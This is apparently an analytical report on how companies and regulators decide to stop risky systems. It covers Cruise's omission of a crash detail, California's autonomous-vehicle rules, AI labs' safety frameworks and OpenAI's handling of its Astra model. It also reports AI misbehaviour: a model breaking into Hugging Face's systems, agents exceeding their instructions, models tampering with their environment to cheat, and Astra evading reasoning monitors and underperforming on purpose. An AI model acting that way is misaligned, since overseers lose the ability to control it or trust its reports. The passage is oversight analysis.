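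On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day, Cruise staff met with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV and played video of the crash. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned what happened next, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting.

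In findings published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended to play the whole video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. No one from Cruise described the dragging aloud, and the company's public account also left it out. The firm found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for a crash a human driver had caused.

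The written crash reports that Cruise sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left out the dragging, and a bad connection can't explain that omission.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver behind the wheel. The Assembly paper incorrectly says that the DMV revoked the permit, though the effect was similar because Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

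Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for three weeks after learning that one of them had dragged a person, until California suspended its driverless operations. On October 26 it paused driverless service everywhere, including in cities that California's order didn't cover. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a crash, and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

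Cruise estimated in the recall filing that, without the change, a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that was right, three more weeks of driving added little risk, and a careful company might have made the same choice openly. But the DMV could not weigh that argument until it knew about the dragging.

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024 for withholding information about the crash. In September, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required extra reporting for at least two years. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

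The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service at the end of 2024, citing increasing competition and the time and money needed to grow the business. Fear of a suspension gives a company in Cruise's position a strong reason to be careful about safety, but also to say as little as possible after a crash.

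### What California now asks companies to report

The new rules, which the state approved on April 28, 2026, ended disengagement reports. The DMV's 2024 draft would have kept the reports and made them monthly instead of annual, a change that San Francisco's transportation agency had welcomed (SFMTA, 2024).

The California DMV changed its mind about disengagement reports after the industry argued that, of the measures the DMV was proposing, disengagements had the weakest connection to safety. The DMV concluded that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". Waymo had also complained about the cost of the draft rules, which still included monthly disengagement reports, and estimated that it would spend tens of millions of dollars on them over the first two years.

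California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists what companies now report instead: system failures, hard braking and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. They also report miles traveled and crashes. Much of this applies to commercial service as well as testing, which closes part of the old gap. Companies would now have to report stops like those in the San Francisco blackout if a person had to move the car.

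Waymo wanted the DMV to compare each company's crash rate with that of human drivers. The DMV refused, because small companies don't drive enough miles to produce a reliable crash rate and because the comparison would come too late for close oversight. The objection is fair for small companies but weaker for Waymo, whose fleet is large enough to produce a reliable rate.

The measure closest to the old disengagement is the system failure, which a company reports when a malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably and the test driver takes over in response. In *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), SFMTA objected that this definition "appears to be entirely subjective" and might be even worse than the old one. The objection has merit because the company has to decide whether a bad decision by the software is a malfunction. If a car misjudges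 a swerving cyclist while all its equipment works normally, the old rule clearly covered a takeover that safety required, but the new rule may not.

Hard braking is much easier to define. A company must report braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second if it cuts the car's speed by at least 3 meters per second. A computer can apply that test without human judgment. But the rule covers only test cars on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, and SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from freeways. The DMV chose the limit to avoid collecting reports of many harmless stops, though the limit also excludes most of the streets where a car is likely to meet a pedestrian.

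From July 1, 2026, police officers who see a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. These notices give the state a record of traffic violations that does not depend on how the company classifies them.

The notice still reaches the DMV through the company. The officer leaves it in the car or sends it to the company, which must forward it within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly paper notes that it isn't clear how they could check whether the company had forwarded the notice. The rules also set no specific penalty for a notice. SFMTA worried that officers would issue few notices because the form relies on a written narrative, which takes longer than ticking boxes.

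Companies also objected to the workload. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, welcomed the end of disengagement reports but complained that the total amount of reporting had grown.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the DMV to set limits for rates of crashes, injuries, disengagements and other events, and to oblige itself to act when a company exceeded one. That would have been closer to a real stop condition, but the final rules set no such limits. The DMV can restrict or revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "unreasonable risk", but Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define the term. The DMV may ask questions about bad numbers in a monthly report, but the numbers don't oblige anyone to stop.

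### Waymo's return to the freeways

The new rules let the DMV restrict part of a company's service without suspending its whole permit, and the department used this power on Waymo within seven months. The case began with a pause that appears to have been voluntary. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several had driven into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Waymo began to return to freeways in late July.

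On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

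Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its record in 2026 is better on stopping than on resuming. It seems to have stopped in May without waiting for a crash or an order, unlike Cruise in 2023. But when it resumed in July, it misjudged whether it had fixed the problem. It now needs the DMV's agreement to return to freeways in California, but it can lift its own pause elsewhere.

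## What AI labs have promised to do at a danger threshold, and who judges

California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways when the company misjudged its own repairs. AI labs, by contrast, work mostly under rules they wrote in their own safety frameworks. A lab's obligations when a model reaches a danger threshold therefore depend heavily on how the lab worded its promise and whom it chose as judge.

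Labs often change the wording of these promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in late September, that it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training runs continue.

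### Adding safeguards, withholding release and halting development

People often confuse three promises that restrict a lab to very different degrees. Suppose a lab finds that its newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the lab has promised only to add safeguards, and they are ready, it can release the model that week. If it has promised to withhold release until the safeguards are good enough, and they aren't, customers have to wait, but the lab's own staff can still use the model, perhaps to build its successor. If it has promised to halt development, work on the successor has to stop too.

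Withholding a release keeps customers from misusing the model, but it does little to prevent theft of the weights or harm the model causes while running on the lab's own computers.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical, and the response at High depends on the type of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release. For cyberattacks, it requires both of these and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against the model acting on its own. For models that speed up AI research, it requires only strong security. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

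*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' frameworks as of December 2025. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and six had both. Amazon's and xAI's had such conditions only for deployment.

Under Amazon's framework, when a model crosses a threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". If the safeguards aren't ready, Amazon must hold back the release. But it has not promised to stop training, so it could keep making a dangerous model more capable without violating the framework.

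The table compares six labs, using METR's excerpts for the last four.

| Lab and version | Threshold for biological or chemical weapons | Promises to withhold release? | Promises to halt development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Only under conditions about rivals | Only under conditions about rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes, from High | Yes, at Critical |
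| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at a severe scale | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, December 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Yes | Yes, if Meta can't reduce the risk |
| xAI, December 2025 | Mainly scores on benchmarks | Yes | No |
| Amazon, December 2025 | The model could guide malicious actors in developing such weapons | Yes | No |

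### Where the thresholds lie and how labs test for them

Some thresholds in the table are easier to move than others. OpenAI compares a model's help with what a novice could do in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Under both definitions, a model still counts as dangerous even if rivals already sell something similar. Meta's word "uniquely" is less clear. It could be read to exclude any scenario that another company's model already makes possible, so the threshold would rise as the industry advanced. xAI uses numerical thresholds, which outsiders can check more easily, but it says that it "may utilize" them.

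A lab can also have no threshold for a particular danger. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. It sets none for cyberattacks. OpenAI's first Critical rating, announced in its *Path to Astra*, was for cybersecurity. An Anthropic model with the same skills would not have crossed a cyber threshold under this policy, although Anthropic says it is free to pause regardless.

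Both companies have a threshold for automated AI research, and each has tried to make it measurable. Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed contains two normal years of progress, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

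OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement applies if its models become superhuman research scientists, or if they produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. The second condition requires progress at about five times the 2024 speed, while Anthropic's threshold applies at twice the speed it would expect without much help from AI. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but similar events at the two companies could meet one threshold and not the other.

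OpenAI has the more detailed testing procedure. It first runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a real attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

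A group of OpenAI leaders then reviews the scores. If they are below the fixed levels, the group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold and recommend no further action. If they are above, it can declare the threshold met or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. The group can also order a deep dive after a low score, but it doesn't have to. If it rechecks only high scores, it will miss more real triggers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This practice works against missing real triggers.

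Anthropic doesn't say which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them, and asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. Its experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not reached the research threshold then in force, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A fixed test that no longer measures the danger would be worse than none. But an outsider can't point to a failed test if the lab never named one, so it matters more who judges at Anthropic.

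### Who decides, and who can change the text

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores but only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The same person appoints the group's members and chair and can act without consulting the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who decides whether a model has reached the threshold can also rewrite the threshold, unless the board intervenes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance OpenAI needs. That seems fair to the safeguards at High, which have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. It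 seems too harsh on the halt at Critical, which is unusually clear.

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

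Anthropic's policy is harder to change than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. Changes are still not rare, and they have both strengthened and weakened the policy. In February the company removed its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. In April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

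Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the company both decides that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and cuts important information from the public report. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was below the threshold, the review that might have caught the error could be skipped unless the trust asked for one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the reports for making the company more open but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

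Other labs tend to say less about who decides. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, most of the twelve frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Three others mentioned a similar role, but Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon and OpenAI did not. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

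### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

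The argument for such a clause is about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival gives away a model that explains how to make a known toxin. An attacker who can't get the instructions from OpenAI's model will use the free one, so OpenAI's filters prevent few attacks but still frustrate honest biologists. The argument holds only if the two models are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model explains the difficult steps better, or the rival later fixes its model, weaker filters at OpenAI would add real danger.

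The clause could also lead several companies to weaken their safeguards. Suppose one lab's safeguards stop 50 percent of misuse attempts and two other labs' safeguards stop 95 percent. If the two more careful labs both had this clause, each could drop to 51 percent and truthfully say that it was still more protective than the weakest lab. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but each lab would judge for itself whether it had met the condition.

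OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't have to announce that it has done so. A lab that wanted to relax its safeguards because of a rival might therefore never need to use the formal clause.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

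The current policy reverses this arrangement. Anthropic now promises certain measures whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It treats the stronger standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. It promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also made commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting the same standards.

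Anthropic's reason is that if careful labs stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research. This reasoning is sound if a pause would give the lead to a less careful lab. But it makes the promise to stop depend on a judgment about competitors' secret work, which is harder to check than a judgment about the lab's own model. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not honor, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

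One partial check is to compare what a lab tells different audiences. A company that tells investors it is well ahead of the field would have trouble justifying a claim in a Risk Report that it has no significant lead.

### How the frameworks score

SaferAI's researchers scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they collected quotations, gave a score and explained it. The weighted totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

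Under their standard for halting, a lab should name a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level that its safeguards have to reach when that sign appears. It should also commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't reach that level, until it can. Most of the companies fell short by attaching phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions like pausing.

The totals measure how complete a document is, not whether a lab will stop. Each of the 65 criteria carries about 1.5 percent of the weight on average. If the criterion on putting development on hold had an average weight, a lab could delete a promise to halt that had earned full marks, improve two other parts of its framework and still score higher than before. The researchers note that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, that the scoring involves judgment, and that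 companies may not do what they have written. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced.

The gap between the best practice and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent against 20 percent. Labs could close much of that gap without new science, by making an executive responsible for risk or giving auditors a role. All twelve labs scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, which is a harder problem.

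### What the law adds

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to make safety frameworks compulsory, at least for the largest developers.

| Law | What binds the lab | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The framework it must publish | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The framework it must publish | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
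| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | The Act and, for labs that sign the code, a framework they must give to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission, through the AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its danger thresholds, but the state doesn't set them. A lab with a strict framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. The SaferAI researchers add that what would count as a violation remains unclear. A court could decide fairly easily whether a lab had published a report, but would find it much harder to decide whether safeguards had been "sufficient".

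The code of practice goes into more detail, requiring labs that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI may already need to add a higher level for cyberattacks, because the top one in its *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same definition as the Critical threshold that Astra met.

The EU's penalties are also the only ones likely to worry a large lab. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so an outside body can stop a release that the lab has judged acceptable. None of the three laws requires a lab to get a regulator's confirmation that a model is below the danger threshold before releasing it.

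### Why two labs keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put their legal duties in a separate document. Anthropic calls its document the Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and said it was both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller one that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) also said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

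One reason for the split between voluntary and legal documents is that the laws define danger differently from the labs. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its legal document covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation of the public, which OpenAI had dropped from the voluntary framework. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the risks it considers most important rather than fit every statute. A lab may also promise more in a voluntary document because missing an ambitious goal there won't lead to a fine.

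The drawback is that a lab's strongest promises can end up in documents that the law may not enforce. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical. Its legal document contains the same danger levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but there OpenAI explicitly promises only that it won't deploy a model while the risk is unacceptable. The legal document allows continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies some limit, but it doesn't require a halt at any particular level. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without adequate safeguards, California might have difficulty showing that it had violated the legal document, which is the one SB 53 enforces. The state could argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices, but no court appears to have decided this.

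The rules for changing the two documents also differ. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company must present important changes to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and publish its reasons within 30 days. The *Preparedness Framework* sets no such deadline for explaining a change, although it contains the promise to halt.

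## Cases in which an AI lab declared its own threshold reached

OpenAI first had to apply its promise to halt development at the Critical level in August 2026, when its tests suggested that a model called Astra might have reached it. The best-known declarations before then, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI in 2025, led to new safeguards but no announced delay.

### Two declarations in 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that its policy then called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These consisted of tighter security for the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one of the tests behind the decision, participants drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those with access to Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that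 its earlier models had crossed the threshold for these protections. It said it could not rule this out for Opus 4, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar declaration on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had said in June that its models were approaching the High level for biological and chemical weapons, and it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. It had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution.

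Both labs therefore acted without waiting for proof that the threshold had been reached, which makes a missed trigger less likely. But both had their safeguards ready on launch day. Either might have privately postponed its launch to finish them, in which case the commitment had more effect than the public record suggests. If neither did, the two cases show that a lab will declare a threshold reached when that requires it to add safeguards, but not whether it would do so when that requires it to stop.

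### Astra, by date

In July 2026, OpenAI was already handling a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In response, OpenAI paused some of its research and training while it tightened security.

OpenAI then tested Astra over several days in early August. On the night of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. It first applied that level for cybersecurity in February with GPT-5.3-Codex,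 whose launch critics disputed.

OpenAI declared the threshold reached very soon after the tests, compared with the average of 19 months that carmakers took in the cases NHTSA investigated. But OpenAI chose when to run the tests, and outsiders can't check whether its staff had seen signs of the capability earlier.

OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

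On August 18, OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A "significant number" of Astra jobs also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. It said the same day that it would rewrite its framework.

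OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert judgment. Astra scored perfectly on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from more recent security flaws. Astra did much better on that test than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

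The release followed on September 3, which was 27 days after the first declaration. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Nobody outside the company can say how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

### What the framework required and what stopped

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for that level. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

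OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls and continued the rest, including smaller training runs and tests. Fortune (2026) wrote that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached this threshold. Axios wrote that it required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's description is closer to what the framework says, but what OpenAI did is closer to Axios' description.

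OpenAI could defend the narrower pause in two ways. The weaker defense is that the halt applies to a model that reaches Critical, and until September 1 OpenAI had not confirmed that its model had done so, though it could not rule it out. This conflicts with OpenAI's stated practice of treating a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule that out. Accepting this defense would also let a lab avoid a halt by taking a long time to finish its tests. OpenAI restarted its largest run during the 25 days between the first announcement and the confirmation.

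The better defense is that OpenAI's duty to halt could have ended within hours. Read literally, the duty lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and the company published a list of new controls on the day it announced the possible Critical rating. If that list was specific enough, OpenAI then had to keep Astra's development adequately protected, and pausing only the unprotected work is a sensible way to do that. Stopping a secure experiment meant to find out how dangerous the model is would also have little safety benefit.

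On this reading, OpenAI kept its promise, but the promise was much weaker than it sounded, because the company writes the standard that ends the halt and judges whether what it has written is enough. The critic who said the 2025 framework was not "much of a commitment" has a stronger case after Astra.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. Such an update would have let the company decide what a Critical model needed before it had one waiting for release. Instead, OpenAI had to work out the new controls while deciding which parts of Astra's development to stop.

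The September 1 confirmation does not seem to have stopped any further work. By then the large run had been going for four days, and OpenAI considered the model ready for release. Any work that OpenAI stopped because of the threshold, it had stopped in August, when it was still uncertain whether the threshold had been reached, so a lab that waited for confirmation before pausing might never have paused.

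### How much the threshold caused

On September 1, OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the July break-in and said it had used the time to secure its training systems. Press reports often present the pause as a response to Astra's capabilities instead. OpenAI has not given exact dates for the pause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced strict controls after the break-in and determined "soon after" that Astra might be Critical.

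Other evidence suggests that the slowdown began before the finding. In the days before the announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But OpenAI told reporters, according to Fortune, that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements can be true if the break-in prompted the pause and OpenAI then added protections it would have needed for Astra anyway.

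The threshold finding had effects of its own. OpenAI had been monitoring training runs and tests that used tools, and after August 7 it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for all Astra work, which kept many jobs paused in mid-August. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to the finding, because the company cited both the break-in and Astra's capabilities as reasons for slowing down.

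The hold also affected Astra's successors more than Astra itself. OpenAI said in September that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of the model. It called the largest run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it isn't clear whether the hold postponed the start of training or interrupted it, which would probably have been more disruptive.

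Only part of the slowdown counts as evidence that OpenAI honored this threshold, because the company might have done much of it even without the framework. The clearest effects of the threshold were the pause on insecure Astra work, the extra monitoring and possibly some of the delay to the release.

### OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI presents the case as its framework working as intended. The company saw a dangerous capability approaching, told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion, slowed down, and released the model after strengthening its protections. It described the slowdown as costly, and the new monitoring uses computing power that could have gone to other work. OpenAI could probably have kept the problem quiet for a while, since Astra was unreleased and the tests were internal.

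Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, was more skeptical, pointing out that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the July break-in because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated the model's abilities. This is a serious criticism of self-assessment, since a lab has to estimate a model's abilities to know which precautions it needs. But it also supports OpenAI's decision to act on Astra before the company was certain, because it had just learned that its estimates could be too low.

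Constantin overstates how much computing power the new monitoring uses. She described it as "a fifth of the machine", but OpenAI's estimate was about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also uses computing power for training and for models without this monitoring, so the monitoring's share of the company's total should be smaller.

The timing of the rewrite could also look suspicious, because a firm can escape a stop condition by rewriting it. OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after it first said that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level. Axios reported that the company considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, out of date for its newest models. The strongest evidence against the suspicion is that OpenAI did not relax the rule before releasing Astra. It judged the model against the old framework and published the resulting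 Critical rating.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI decided to release Astra based on its own judgment that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and restrictions on risky accounts to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

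The company also had to consider harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. In one set of tests, a model could cheat on a difficult task by interfering with the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But a model can behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to warn that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable across settings.

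OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorized. On release day, the company disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

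OpenAI answered that these failures mostly occurred when testers had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior. This is a reasonable argument for a limited release, but OpenAI was relying more on Astra to behave well while its monitors were becoming less able to detect misbehavior, and no outside body had to agree that this was acceptable.

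OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the monitoring result even though the result weakened the case for its own product. Merck's July 2001 report to the FDA on the Vioxx trials was much less open. With Astra, a regulator or customer could at least see what was wrong and disagree with the decision.

### Later stops that did not depend on a threshold

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites during the summer. Within hours it again paused training of its latest models, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

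The following Monday, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

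OpenAI did not attribute either decision to a model reaching High or Critical, which are levels of capability. The September stops concerned what models had done or were inclined to do. A lab may need to stop for a reason that even well-designed capability thresholds don't cover.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best evidence that OpenAI will give up something valuable on its own judgment. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, a natural place to launch a new model. The delay had a commercial cost, but it also had some political value, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump that day and the industry was under pressure to show restraint.

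Press reports about pauses are often broader than the companies' own statements. Condon wrote that OpenAI had "halted development of its models" twice in three months. OpenAI says that in the first of these pauses it stopped "certain frontier training" for two weeks and then continued with smaller work. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown in 2026, but these calls shouldn't count as pauses because they commit nobody to stopping a particular training run.

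### What has happened to the rewrite

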